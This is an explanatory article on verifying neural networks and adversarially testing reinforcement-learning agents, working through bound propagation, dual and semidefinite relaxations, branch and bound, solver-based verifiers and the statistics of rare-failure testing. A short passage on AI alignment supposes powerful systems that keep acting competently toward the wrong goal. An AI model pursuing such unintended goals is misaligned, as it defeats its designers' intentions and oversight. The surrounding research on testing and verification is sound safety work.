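# Verifying neural networks and adversarially testing reinforcement-learning agents against worst-case failures

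## Worst-case failures and the kinds of evidence about them

Neural network verification and adversarial testing are two ways of finding out whether a machine-learning system can fail badly on inputs that were rare or absent in its training. Verification tries to prove mathematically that no input in a stated set causes a failure. Adversarial testing searches for inputs that cause failures, and some versions also estimate how often those inputs occur. Both exist because the usual test, which scores a system on a sample of ordinary cases, measures average performance and gives little information about the system's worst results.

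### Average and worst-case performance

A neural network is a function from numbers to numbers. An image classifier takes the brightness values of the pixels, returns one score for each category, and picks the category with the highest score. The network computes these scores in layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a table of weights, adds a constant vector, and applies a simple function to every entry of the result. The most common such function is the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the average error over a large set of examples is small, and developers then measure accuracy on examples kept out of training. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, note that this procedure assumes that every example comes independently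 from one fixed distribution, and they consider it insufficient where safety is critical.

A network can pass such a test and still be easy to fool. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) show a photograph that a classifier labels a three-toed sloth with more than 99% confidence. After a change of at most 0.0078 in each pixel, the classifier labels it a race car, again with more than 99% confidence. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is about two steps out of 255, too little for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial input because someone calculated the change to produce the error.

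Reinforcement-learning agents have the same weakness in another form. Such an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Its policy is the rule, here usually a neural network, by which it chooses actions from what it observes. An episode is one run from a starting situation to an end. The policy and environment affect each other over many steps, in what engineers call a closed loop, so a small early mistake can carry the agent into situations it has never seen, even without an attacker. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues studied agents that navigated three-dimensional mazes as well as people did on average, and found surprisingly simple mazes in which the same agents never reached the goal. Randomly generated mazes almost never exposed the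 problem.

### Specifications, counterexamples and verifiers

A failure is a failure only against some standard. A specification states precisely which outputs or behaviours are acceptable for which inputs or situations, and a counterexample is a concrete input or situation that violates it. Dvijotham and colleagues write a specification for a network f as a pair of sets:

for every x in S_in, f(x) lies in S_out.

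For the sloth, S_in would contain every image that differs from the original by at most ε in each pixel, where ε is the perturbation radius, and S_out would contain every list of scores in which the score for "sloth" is higher than the score for "race car". The same form covers quite different requirements, such as that an output never falls when an input rises, or that the answer stays the same when any k pixels change. For a simulated walking body, the specification might be that the head never drops below a certain height.

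A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network meets a specification on every input in the stated set. One way to pose this task is to find the maximum, over all inputs in S_in, of the score for "race car" minus the score for "sloth". If the maximum is below zero, no allowed change makes the network classify the sloth as a race car. Dvijotham and colleagues prove that finding this maximum exactly is NP-hard in general, so the running time of every known exact method can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

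A verifier is sound if it never reports "proved" when a counterexample exists, and complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. *A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) compares complete and incomplete methods. Complete methods do well on small networks, but in the worst case they enumerate every possibility, and scaling them up was an open problem when the paper appeared. Incomplete methods compute only an upper bound on the largest violation. If the bound is below zero, the specification holds, but it may also hold when the bound is zero or higher.

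A verifier can be sound, meaning it never makes a false claim, but incomplete, meaning it can't prove every true one. For example, a toy network might copy one input between 0 and 1 into two units and subtract one from the other, so that its output is always 0. A verifier that records only the range of each unit calculates that the difference lies between −1 and 1. It therefore returns "unknown" when asked to prove that the output stays below 0.5, even though the statement is true.

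The computer scientist Seshia frames verification as asking whether a system and its environment, running together, meet a specification. The answer is either a proof that they do or a counterexample. A proof about an agent therefore needs a mathematical description of both its policy and the world in which it acts.

### What a study can deliver

The strongest result is a proof that holds for every input in a set, including untried inputs that an attacker might find later. The proof applies only to the inputs and property in its specification. For example, a proof that one photograph is safe for changes up to size ε does not cover slightly larger changes, rotations of the image, or other photographs. The usual set is a small box of perturbations around an image, and researchers have questioned how relevant it is to failures in practice.

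A study can instead bound the failure probability, the chance that an episode drawn from a stated distribution ends in failure. For example, it might show with 95% confidence that an agent fails in fewer than one episode in 10,000. This requires only the ability to run episodes and recognise failures, without access to the inside of the network or a model of the environment. But the bound holds only for the stated distribution, so a bound for a delivery robot on dry pavements no longer applies when the robot moves to icy ones. Nor does it apply when an opponent deliberately picks the worst situation instead of drawing one at random.

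A single counterexample refutes the claim that a system always meets its specification, and engineers can replay it, look for the cause and train on it. But it doesn't show how common such failures are. The maze results would have different implications if the bad mazes made up a tenth of those the agents will meet than if they made up a billionth.

A search that finds no counterexample does not prove that none exists. Kohli and colleagues report that many image classifiers that looked robust under weak attacks scored essentially 0% under stronger ones. Gowal and colleagues give an example in which even projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that most increases the error, fails to find the worst case. A strong search that finds no failure is still some reason for confidence, but quantifying that confidence requires knowing how likely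 the search was to find a failure if one existed, which is usually unknown.

An attack can give a lower bound on the share of inputs where a network is vulnerable, and a verifier can give an upper bound. Suppose a network classifies 100 test images correctly, an attack changes its answer on 20 of them, and a sound verifier proves 70 others safe. The true share of vulnerable images is then between 20% and 30%, because neither the attack nor the verifier settled the remaining ten. The 70% is the certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the answer.

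### Why random testing is weak

Random testing means running an agent on situations drawn from their ordinary distribution and counting failures. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes an episode in terms of a starting situation X, which the tester can choose, and further randomness Z in the agent and the environment, which the tester can neither choose nor see. The outcome c(X, Z) is 1 for a catastrophic failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability p is the average of c over X and Z.

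Suppose that n independent episodes pass without a failure. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants 95% confidence can rule out every value of p that would have made the clean record less than 5% likely, and the boundary is where

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

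A thousand episodes without a failure therefore show, at that level of confidence, only that p is below 0.3%. Medicine has used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications, credits the formula to Hanley, and restricts it to n above 30. By this rule, a surgeon with 100 uneventful operations has shown a complication rate below 3%, a bound too weak to be reassuring if the complication is a severed bile duct. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* raises the question of how thorough the methods for detecting the adverse event were. This matters equally for agents, because a failure that nobody notices is counted as a success.

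Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company that judges one at-fault accident to outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. If the acceptable rate is one crash per 100 million miles, setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n = 300 million miles, all of them free of crashes. Testing for only 100 million miles would be too little, because a car that crashes at exactly the acceptable rate has a 37% chance of driving that far without a crash. At 200 million miles the chance is still about 14%.

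*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock at the research organisation RAND, does the same calculation for real roads. American drivers were then killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars match that rate, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour about 12.5 years. Under the report's formula for tests with failures, a single death raises the requirement to roughly 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than only bounding it, requires observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. If the company changes the software in a way that could affect crashes, it needs some further argument to apply the old record to the new version.

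Common failures need much less testing. Reported injuries occurred at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, and just under four million miles without an injury are enough to show that a rate is no higher than that. Random testing also measures averages well. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how quickly sample averages approach the true average, implies that about 15,000 test images suffice for 95% confidence that a classifier's true error rate is at most one percentage point above the measured one. That many are enough because each image can add at most one error. If a single event can count as much as 100 million ordinary miles, the same inequality requires 10^16 times as many samples. That figure reflects the looseness of the inequality as much as the difficulty of the problem. The 3/n rule gives a more useful estimate, but it also shows that rare, severe failures require far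 more samples.

By the same rule, a tester needs about 3/p episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, where p is the probability of failure per episode. In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, a typical simulated humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester would need about 330,000 episodes, more than the agent's entire training took. Adversarial testing tries to reduce this number by choosing situations where failure is more likely, and verification does not use sampling.

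### Where the pairing came from

Formal verification and the simulation of rare events are both much older than deep learning, but treating them as two halves of one problem about learned systems was new in the late 2010s. cleverhans' *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (June 2017), a post on a machine-learning security blog, discussed them together. Models at the time broke so easily that testing them on unusual inputs was enough to expose their flaws. The post predicted that once defences improved, researchers would need verification to judge them, but added that "so far we only know how to test."

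By February 2018, AI alignment, the field concerned with keeping AI systems to their designers' intentions, had also arrived at verification and adversarial testing, along with transparency, the inspection of what goes on inside a network. Researchers in the field worried about systems powerful enough to do irreversible damage quickly, for which good average performance is no reassurance. The failures that mattered most were those in which a system keeps acting competently but towards the wrong goal, rather than merely blundering in an unfamiliar situation. Neither verification nor adversarial testing looked sufficient alone. If the first failure takes about two seconds to find and each new one takes twice as long as the one before, the tenth takes about 17 minutes and the fortieth about 35,000 years. Verification needs a formal specification, and it was unclear what that should be when the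 aim is to avoid catastrophe in general.

One group at DeepMind, the AI company, worked on both verification and adversarial testing. Dvijotham and colleagues' paper on a sound but incomplete verification method won the best paper award at the 2018 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. That December, Uesato and colleagues, including Dvijotham and Kohli, published the agent-evaluation paper. They describe adversarial testing as making weak assumptions and offering no guarantees, which is nearly the reverse of verification.

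Kohli and colleagues summarised this work on 28 March 2019. They defined a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with a system's specification and set out three tasks: testing efficiently whether a system meets its specification, training it so that it does, and proving that it does. Training is connected to the other two tasks because a bound on the worst violation can serve as a training target if it is quick to compute. They acknowledged that most research until then had dealt with small perturbations, typically of images. They had no ready specification for the behaviour people want from more capable systems, and proposed that such systems start from partial human specifications and learn the rest from feedback.

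## How a verifier proves a property of a network

A verifier has to check a statement about infinitely many inputs with a finite calculation. It uses a relaxation, a simpler set that contains every value the network can produce and usually some that it can't. If nothing in this set violates the specification, the network can't violate it either. A loose relaxation takes little compute but often contains violations that no real input produces. Most research on verifiers therefore aims to tighten the relaxation, or to divide the problem into smaller parts until a loose one is good enough.

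A network small enough to check by hand is enough to show the main methods. Two inputs, x1 and x2, each lie between −1 and 1. The network computes

z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2, y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2),

and the claim to prove is that y never exceeds 2.5. The claim is true. If z1 and z2 are both positive, y equals 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, y equals that one, which is also at most 2. If neither is positive, y is 0. But this argument lists every combination of signs, and a network with n ReLUs can have 2^n of them. A verifier tries to reach the same conclusion without going through the whole list.

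### Carrying bounds through the layers

Interval bounds, the method that needs the least computation, records only the range of each unit. Suppose each input j to a layer lies within a distance r_j of a central value. Each output's range is then centred on the layer's ordinary output at those central values, and extends on either side by the sum of |w_j|·r_j, where w_j are the weights. The method then applies the ReLU to both ends of the range. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. In the example, z1 and z2 each range from −2 to 2, so each ReLU ranges from 0 to 2 and the bound is y ≤ 4. But y cannot reach 4, because z1 and z2 would both have to equal 2, which would need x1 = 2. The bound is loose for the same reason as in the toy network that subtracted an input from itself: the method computes each range separately, without accounting for shared inputs.

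Linear bound propagation keeps track of the shared inputs by bounding each unit with a linear function of the inputs instead of a pair of numbers. The only obstacle is the ReLU, which isn't linear. If a ReLU's input z lies between l and u and both have the same sign, the unit is stable: it either passes its input unchanged or outputs zero, and needs no approximation. If l is negative and u positive, the unit is unstable, and two straight lines enclose it:

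α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is 0.5·z + 1. Replacing both ReLUs by their upper lines gives

y ≤ 0.5·z1 + 1 + 0.5·z2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The two x2 terms have cancelled, which couldn't happen with intervals. The bound has fallen from 4 to 3 but is still above 2.5, so a verifier that stopped here would return "unknown".

In a deep network the calculation runs backwards from the output. CROWN, the best-known version, replaces each ReLU in the last hidden layer with a line. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line where the ReLU's coefficient is positive and the lower line where it is negative. It then substitutes the weights of the layer before and repeats until the bound depends only on the inputs. The largest value of this linear function over a box is easy to find, because each input can be set to whichever end of its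 range gives the larger value. Choosing the lines requires l and u for every ReLU, so CROWN first computes them by running the same procedure on each hidden unit, starting from the first layer.

The slope α of the lower line can be chosen within an allowed range, and the choice can change the bound considerably. Suppose the output were 0.5·z1 − ReLU(z1), whose true maximum is 0. Replacing the ReLU by α·z1 gives (0.5 − α)·z1, which can be as large as 1 if α is 0 or 1, but is always 0 if α is 0.5. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *SDP-CROWN* that the original CROWN sets the slopes by a rule of thumb, while a later version, α-CROWN, adjusts them by gradient steps to improve the final bound. Every slope in the allowed range gives a valid bound, so the adjustment can't make a proof unsound. It has no effect in the running example, because that calculation uses only upper lines.

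### Multipliers as prices

Dvijotham and colleagues reach similar bounds by another route. They cut the connections between the layers and charge a price for any mismatch. In the example, let z1 and z2 be free numbers between −2 and 2, no longer tied to the inputs, and maximise

ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) + μ1·(x1 + x2 − z1) + μ2·(x1 − x2 − z2).

In any real run of the network, both brackets are zero, so the expression equals y. The maximisation includes every real run, so the maximum is at least as large as any real y, whatever the values of the Lagrange multipliers μ1 and μ2.

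Relaxing the constraints that link the variables makes the problem easy, because each variable can then be maximised separately. With both multipliers at 0, the maximum is 4, the same as the interval bound. With both at 0.25 it is 3.5, and at 0.5 it is 3. Multipliers that are too large make the bound worse again, and at 1 it is 6. All of these bounds are valid, so a verifier can improve the multipliers step by step, stop when its time runs out, and use the best bound it has found. The bound is a convex function of the multipliers, so the search can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global.

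In a full network there is a price for each unit's linear step and another for its activation. Each piece of the maximisation then involves a single number, and for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling units a formula gives the answer. This made the method more general than most of its predecessors, which depended on the network being made of straight pieces. For ReLU networks, Dvijotham and colleagues prove that the best prices give exactly the bound of an earlier linear program by Ehlers, which encloses each ReLU in the triangle between its upper line and the lines 0 and z. (A linear program maximises a linear function subject to linear constraints.)

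That result also explains why no choice of multipliers can bring the example's bound below 3. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both z1 and z2 equal 1 and both ReLUs output 1, but each triangle allows an output of 1.5. Any method that encloses the two ReLUs separately, using the same ranges, must also allow both outputs to be 1.5. Researchers call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

### Bounding several neurons together

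A verifier can get past the barrier by considering which combinations of values are possible. In the example, the pairs (z1, z2) that real inputs produce form a diamond, |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2. The separate ranges describe a square with twice the area. On the diamond, one bound holds for both ReLUs together:

ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) ≤ 0.5·z1 + 0.5·z2 + 1.

The two sides are equal at all four corners of the diamond, and the left side is convex, so it can't exceed the right side anywhere in the diamond. Substituting the inputs gives y ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2, which is the exact maximum, without splitting into cases.

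The number of such bounds grows quickly as more neurons are combined, which makes them slow to compute. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) combines neurons with coefficients of −1, 0 or 1, which allows 4 combinations for a pair of neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. It computes joint bounds for only two or three neurons, chosen by a score for how much looseness each one causes, and bounds the rest separately. This method solved 301 of 344 questions about small digit-recognition networks, with a limit of nearly four hours per question. Separate bounds alone solved 202, and joint bounds for nearly all the neurons solved only 94 because they took so long to compute. On one of the six networks, however, joint bounds for nearly all the neurons solved all 36 questions, while the partial method solved 29.

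Semidefinite relaxations capture these dependencies in a more systematic way. Write a ReLU's input as z = u − v, where u is the positive part and v the negative part, so that the ReLU outputs u. At least one of the two is always zero, so u·v = 0. Now multiply the list (1, u, v) by itself to make a table of products:

| | 1 | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | u | v |
| **u** | u | U | 0 |
| **v** | v | 0 | V |

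Here U stands for u² and V for v². A table made in this way is always positive semidefinite, meaning that multiplying it on both sides by the same list of three numbers never gives a negative result. The relaxation keeps this property but drops the requirement that U be exactly u² and V exactly v². The resulting problem is convex, and a solver can handle it. Constraints on squared distances become linear constraints on U and V, so the relaxation can represent a ball of inputs as well as a box.

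Ordinary bound propagation can give loose bounds when the specification limits the total size of a change rather than the change in each pixel. Total size is usually measured by the Euclidean or ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The allowed changes then form a ball, but bound propagation computes its linear bounds over a box, and the smallest box around an n-dimensional ball has corners √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. Semidefinite methods avoid this looseness, but traditional versions need about n² variables for a layer of n neurons, and their running time grows with roughly the cube of n. Chiu and colleagues put the practical limit of these versions at about 10,000 neurons.

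SDP-CROWN is a compromise between the two. It takes the slopes from α-CROWN and uses the semidefinite relaxation only to improve the constant term of each linear bound, which adds one adjustable number per layer. Suppose the inputs in the example lie in the disc x1² + x2² ≤ 1 instead of the square. Both z1 and z2 then range from −√2 to √2, and separate lines give y ≤ x1 + √2, which is at most about 2.41. SDP-CROWN lowers the constant from √2 to 1, so the bound becomes y ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2, which is exact. For one layer of n ReLUs centred on zero, the constant can shrink by a factor of up to √n, and the paper proves that no better constant exists for the same slopes. For deeper networks, the evidence comes from experiments.

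The largest of these used a network with 2.47 million weights and about 65,000 neurons, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. On 200 test images, α-CROWN reached a certified accuracy of 2.5%. BICCOS, a stronger verifier that also divides the problem into cases, reached 6%, and SDP-CROWN reached 63.5% in about a quarter of BICCOS's time. Attacks showed that no sound verifier could exceed 72.5%. These conditions were somewhat favourable to SDP-CROWN, because Chiu and colleagues had retrained all their networks so that no layer could stretch distances much. On such networks, even a crude calculation that multiplies the largest stretch of each layer certified 47.5% in about a second. On a small fully connected network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, SDP-CROWN certified 32.5%, compared with 53% for a full semidefinite method.

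*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* describes a successor to SDP-CROWN that removes much of this dependence on special training. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace the weakness to the shape that SDP-CROWN carries from layer to layer. A layer's weights turn a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, which SDP-CROWN encloses in another ellipsoid whose axes line up with the coordinates. If the tilted ellipsoid is long and thin, the enclosure is far too large. The new method keeps the tilted ellipsoid and adjusts the slopes instead of inheriting them. Doing this exactly would require a large semidefinite constraint at every step, so the method checks a simpler condition on the sum of each row of the matrix. This condition is stricter than necessary, so the method is still sound.

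On five networks without the special training, certified accuracy rose by between 17 and 57.5 percentage points over the best earlier result. With division into cases, the gains were between 27 and 63.5 points. The largest gain was on an MNIST network, where certified accuracy rose from 33% to 96.5%, with an attack-based ceiling of 98.5%. The method left more inputs undecided on the CIFAR-10 networks. On one of them, it certified 49%, and the ceiling was 63.5%. All of these tests concern ℓ2 changes, so they don't show that the method would help with the more common specification that limits each pixel separately, where ordinary bound propagation already suits the shape of the input set.

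### Dividing the problem into cases

When a bound is inconclusive, a verifier can split the problem and try again. In the example, the bound of 3 is too weak, so split on the sign of z1. If z1 ≤ 0, its ReLU outputs 0 and y = ReLU(z2) ≤ 2, which settles that half. If z1 ≥ 0, its ReLU passes z1 unchanged and only the second needs a line:

y ≤ z1 + 0.5·z2 + 1 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 3.

This is no improvement, so the verifier splits again on z2. If z2 ≤ 0, then y = z1 ≤ 2. If z2 ≥ 0, then y = z1 + z2 = 2·x1 ≤ 2. The three finished cases cover every input, so the claim is proved.

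Branch and bound does the same on a large scale. The verifier keeps a list of undecided cases, computes a bound for each, discards those that satisfy the specification and splits the rest. If it finds a counterexample, it stops and returns it. Verifiers usually run an attack first, since a quick search finds most counterexamples sooner than splitting does. For networks with only a few inputs, splitting the input ranges often works better than splitting on the signs of hidden units. An image has thousands of inputs, so verifiers for image classifiers usually split on ReLUs.

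Each split also supplies information that the bounds can use. Suppose a later layer in a larger network needed an upper bound on 2·x1 + x2. Over the whole box the answer is 3, at x1 = x2 = 1. In the case where z1 ≤ 0, however, that point is impossible, because x1 + x2 may not be positive. A multiplier brings the constraint into the bound. For any β ≥ 0,

2·x1 + x2 ≤ 2·x1 + x2 − β·(x1 + x2),

because the subtracted term is zero or negative throughout this case. With β = 0 the right-hand side reaches 3 over the box, with β = 0.5 it reaches 2, and with β = 1 it reaches 1, which is the true maximum. β-CROWN gives each split a multiplier of this kind and adjusts it along with the slopes. In the verifier built by Chiu and colleagues for their 2026 paper, each new case starts from the multipliers of the case it came from, so a few steps of adjustment are enough.

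The multipliers are also needed for completeness. Once every unstable ReLU has a fixed sign, the network is linear within each case, but each case covers only part of the input box. A bound over the whole box could therefore stay too high even after every sign is fixed. With the best multipliers, the bound is exact for each such case, so the search must eventually end, though it may take 2^n cases for n unstable ReLUs.

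How many cases the search needs depends heavily on which ReLU it splits first. A common rule, BaBSR, quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound. A more careful rule, FSB, uses those estimates to make a shortlist, then tries each split on it and measures the result. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try two successive splits before committing to one, but only near the top of the search, where a bad choice adds the most work. In one version of their score, a split that fixes the signs of *a* other neurons in one half and *b* in the other receives *a*·*b*/(*a* + *b* + 1). A split that fixes 5 and 5 scores about 2.3, while one that fixes 9 and 1 scores about 0.8. The formula favours balanced splits because an unbalanced one leaves one half nearly as hard as before.

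They added lookahead to two verifiers that work very differently. In Marabou, which runs on ordinary processors, lookahead raised the number of solved questions in one set of 235 from 30 to 47. The gain depends on the lookahead depth. With four of the five other depths they tried on the same set, Marabou solved 36. On digit-recognition networks the changes were small, and in two comparisons Marabou solved slightly fewer questions with lookahead. In α,β-CROWN, a verifier built around the CROWN methods, questions that needed splitting ran 15% to 24% faster on average, but the verifier solved only two more of 1,072 questions. Lookahead saves time on hard questions but can slow down easy ones. One hard question took 66 seconds instead of 538, while an easy one took 2.5 seconds instead of 0.2.

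Another way to shorten the search is to bound the worst case from both above and below. Any input the verifier tries gives a value that the network really attains, so the true maximum is at least that high. In the example, x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 gives y = 2, and the linear bound is 3, so the true maximum lies between 2 and 3. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) looks for such inputs with an optimiser that represents each ReLU exactly, again as a positive and a negative part whose product is zero. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, it found markedly worse cases than projected gradient descent did. The search can stop once the two bounds are close enough, and the result is then a safety margin rather than a yes or no. The pattern of active and inactive neurons at the worst input found also helps to choose the next split.

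### Solvers and learned conflicts

An older approach treats the network as a system of equations and uses a general-purpose solver to check whether any input violates the specification. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, adapts simplex, the classic algorithm for linear programs. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output, and doesn't initially require the two to match. Simplex finds values that satisfy all the linear equations. If a ReLU's output then doesn't match its input, the algorithm changes one of them to fit and adjusts other variables until the equations hold again. It splits a ReLU into two cases only when repeated corrections have failed.

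To look for a violation in the example, Reluplex would add the constraint y ≥ 2.5. It might start with both inputs at 0 and both ReLU outputs at 1.25. These outputs add up to 2.5, but each ReLU should output 0. Raising both z1 and z2 to 1.25 would fix this but requires x1 = 1.25, which is outside the box. After more failed repairs, the algorithm would split on a sign and find contradictions in every case. Delaying the splits helps because many ReLUs in a large network may never need one.

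Later solvers also record why a case failed so that they can avoid repeating it, a technique borrowed from programs for logical satisfiability. NeuralSAT treats the state of each ReLU, active or inactive, as a true-or-false variable. It chooses values for some of these variables, then uses bounds and linear programming to check whether a violation is still possible. Suppose it finds a contradiction when neurons 3 and 7 are active and neuron 9 is inactive. It records the rule "3 is inactive, or 7 is inactive, or 9 is active" and never tries that combination again, whatever the states of the other neurons. Li and colleagues describe this kind of search as a symbolic form of branch and bound. Ordinary branch and bound doesn't record why a case failed, so it may have to refute the same combination many times.

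Verifiers based on bound propagation can use the same information in the form of cutting planes, extra inequalities that remove part of a relaxation without removing any real behaviour that could still violate the specification. To write them down, give each unstable ReLU an indicator r that is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is inactive. In the example, the ReLU's output a then satisfies

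a ≤ 2·r and a ≤ z + 2·(1 − r).

If r must be 0 or 1, these constraints together with a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z describe the ReLU exactly. A mixed-integer solver can use them directly, though its running time grows quickly with the number of indicators. If r may also be any fraction between 0 and 1, averaging the two constraints gives a ≤ 0.5·z + 1, which is the upper line from before.

Now suppose the verifier has refuted the case in which both ReLUs are active, where y = 2·x1 ≤ 2. Any remaining violation must have at least one of them inactive, so r1 + r2 ≤ 1. Adding up a ≤ 2·r for the two ReLUs gives y ≤ 2·(r1 + r2) ≤ 2. One refuted case and one cut have settled all the others. BICCOS collects cuts like this from every refuted case. If the case had a set of active neurons P and a set of inactive neurons N, the cut is

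(sum of r over P) − (sum of r over N) ≤ |P| − 1,

where |P| is the number of neurons in P. Exactly one combination of zeros and ones for these neurons breaks the inequality, and it is the one that the verifier has already refuted.

A shorter cut removes more cases, so Marabou's method, PICID, uses the proof of a contradiction to find which decisions caused it. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, look for combinations of decisions that lead to a contradiction before the search reaches them. Their method fixes each unstable ReLU as active and then as inactive, computes quick bounds, and records which other ReLUs each choice forces into one state. These implications can rule out cases without any new bound calculation, and can shorten cuts by removing decisions that follow from the others.

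In Marabou, this raised the number of proofs from 99 to 124 on the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark ACAS Xu and from 102 to 137 on digit recognition. On a third benchmark, of language-processing networks, proofs rose from 242 to 266, but the number of counterexamples found fell from 596 to 575. Davis and Wu attribute the fall to the changed search order, which can delay reaching the case that contains a counterexample. The gains in α,β-CROWN were much smaller, between one and four extra proofs on each of four benchmarks. On one of these, the average number of cases per question fell from about 9,100 to 2,700, but the average time for a proof fell only from 17.9 to 16.1 seconds, so the number of cases is a poor measure of speed when the time per case changes.

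### Graphics processors and clipping

Much of the recent progress has been in bound propagation, in large part because it suits graphics processors (GPUs). Carrying bounds through a network is mostly matrix multiplication, as is running or training the network. A GPU performs the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, so it can bound thousands of cases in one batch. The simplex method is harder to speed up this way because each step depends on the one before. Solvers also tend to take different steps on different cases, which makes it difficult to run many cases in parallel.

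*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) compared its GPU routine for tightening bounds with Gurobi, a leading commercial solver for linear programs. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds a round, even when stopped after ten steps. The GPU routine took 0.0028 seconds, making it about 880 times faster, with similar accuracy. A solver may give the best possible bound for a case, but in the same time a GPU can split the case many times and bound all the pieces.

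Clip-and-Verify uses this speed to extract more from information that the verifier already has. In the example, the first linear bound was y ≤ x1 + 2. It was too weak to prove the claim for the whole box, but it does prove it wherever x1 ≤ 0.5. Only the inputs with x1 between 0.5 and 1 remain. On this smaller box, z1 and z2 both range from −0.5 to 2, the upper line for each ReLU becomes 0.8·z + 0.4, and

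y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

The proof requires no splits. An ordinary verifier that halved the range of x1 would get a bound of about 2.67 on the upper half and have to split again.

Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. The method shrinks the input box to the smallest box that still contains every undecided input, then recalculates the range of every neuron from stored linear bounds. On one network with about 6,200 hidden neurons, this recalculation took 0.3 seconds per case, while carrying the bounds through the network again could take 10 seconds. Complete clipping is slower but more precise. It tightens the range of individual neurons directly, using a multiplier for each constraint as in the bound on 2·x1 + x2 above. For a single constraint, the best multiplier is always either zero or a value that makes one input's coefficient zero. In that example the coefficients are 2 − β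 and 1 − β, so the candidates are 0, 1 and 2. The routine sorts these values and picks the best one, without a general solver. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time.

The table compares α,β-CROWN with and without clipping on three benchmarks from the yearly verification competition. The times are totals for the questions solved.

| Benchmark | Cases, no clipping | Cases, complete clipping | Time, no clipping | Time, relaxed clipping | Time, complete clipping |
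|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc (neural controllers) | 142.3 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 98 s | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 150 s | 169 s |
| nn4sys (computer systems) | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 1,166 s | 2,846 s |

The 96% reduction on the first benchmark is the paper's headline result, but it shortened the running time by only about a quarter. On nn4sys, complete clipping halved the number of cases but nearly doubled the running time. Across all three benchmarks, clipping let the verifier answer only one more question.

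Clipping made more difference on problems that had been out of reach. Two tasks required proving that a neural controller keeps a simulated quadrotor drone stable across a wide range of states. Without clipping, the verifier finished neither within three days. With complete clipping, it finished the first in about 22 hours and the second in about 29, after working through more than a billion cases in each. The gain on image classifiers was smaller but steady. On a benchmark of CIFAR-100 networks, which sort photographs into 100 categories, adding clipping to BICCOS raised the number of properties proved from 121 to 131, out of at most 168 that could be proved.

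## What theory says about the limits of proof and of testing

Every complete verifier can take exponential time on some networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed why: deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check by running the network on it. But a fast method for finding counterexamples in every network would also give a fast way to solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check, including timetabling and breaking most encryption.

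### A logical formula as a network

The proof turns a formula into a network. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, work through an example with four true-or-false variables:

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D).

Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not A" is 1 − A. Each bracket, called a clause, becomes a single ReLU. If its three terms are p, q and r, the network computes

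1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r),

which is 0 if all three terms are 0 and 1 if any of them is 1. The network then adds up the three clauses. If A, B and C are true and D is false, the output is 3. If A and C are true and B is false, the middle clause fails and the output is 2. The specification "the output stays below 3" therefore has a counterexample exactly when some assignment makes the whole formula true. For formulas of this kind, every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

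A network also accepts fractions. If every input is 0.5, the terms of each clause add up to 1.5 and every clause outputs 1, whatever the formula. Katz and colleagues added a component to exclude such inputs, but Sälzer and Lange show that it lets through every value between 0 and 1. Their replacement computes

ReLU(0.5 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.5

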